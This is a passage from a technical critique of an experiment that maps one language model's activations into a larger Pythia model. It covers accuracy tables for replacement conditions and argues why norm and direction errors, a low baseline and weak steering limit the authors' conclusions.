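Before this test, the map had scored very well, with an R² of 0.88 and an average cosine of 0.97 between the converted activations and the larger model's own. Both scores come from activations scaled to length 1, because Zhang and Xin trained the map to predict those. The converted activations therefore had an average norm of 0.85, while the larger model's own averaged 68.70. The training target caused this roughly 80-fold gap, so the gap is not evidence of a difference between the models.

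| Condition | Accuracy | Approximate number correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0884 | 35 of 396 |
| The larger model's own activations put back | 0.0884 | 35 |
| Text written by the smaller model instead of the passage | 0.0833 | 33 |
| Small addition of the converted activations | 0.0926 | 37 |
| Partial replacement, at a setting of 0.30 | 0.0488 | 19 |
| Full replacement | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Full replacement, rescaled to the native norm | 0.0076 | 3 |
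| Converted activations from other questions | 0.0059 | 2 |
| Random vectors with the native norm | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0.0025 | 1 |

Putting the larger model's own activations back changed nothing, so the replacement code worked. Correcting the norm raised the score only from about one question to three, so a difference in scale cannot fully explain the failure.

An average cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, so an activation rescaled to length 68.7 still has an error of length 16 at right angles to the correct direction. Activations for different questions may share a large common component and differ by less than 16. The map could then reproduce the common component well and lose what distinguishes one question from another.

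In the control, activations from other questions did almost as well as activations from the right question, which fits this explanation. Zhang and Xin conclude instead that the remaining signal comes from the link between an activation and its question, but two correct answers in one condition and three in the other are too few to support that.

The low baseline limits several other conclusions. The larger model answered only 35 questions correctly without any change, so every destructive condition leaves between zero and three correct answers. Zhang and Xin infer that the norm gap contributed little compared with the error in direction. But a model that already fails on almost every question cannot get much worse, so the experiment cannot measure the two contributions separately.

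The test was also unlikely to find a benefit, because the larger model had already read the full passage and it is not clear what a smaller model could add. Even the smaller model's written text did not help. The small addition of converted activations had at most about 1 per cent of the native activation's norm, which is far weaker than typical steering, and its apparent gain of two questions is well within chance.

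Replacing whole activations is also much harder than moving a steering vector. A steering vector shifts the target's own activation along one direction, so an error in the map affects only that shift, whereas full replacement puts every error into the model's computation at every token of the prompt. The Pythia result does not show that mapped steering vectors fail. A map can explain activations poorly and still move a vector well. For example, the map from Gemma to Qwen explained only 13 per cent of the variance on the truthfulness texts, yet the truthfulness vector kept 69 per cent of the native effect.

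Chen and colleagues had more success with full replacement. When they converted activations from GPT-2 small and ran the remaining layers of GPT-2 medium on them, the larger model's loss on web text rose from 2.77 to 3.08. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, it rose from 3.14 to 3.99, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than half. A model could still write recognisable text after such an increase, but could easily fail at questions that require several steps. The two studies are therefore compatible, although they used different models and fitted the map differently.
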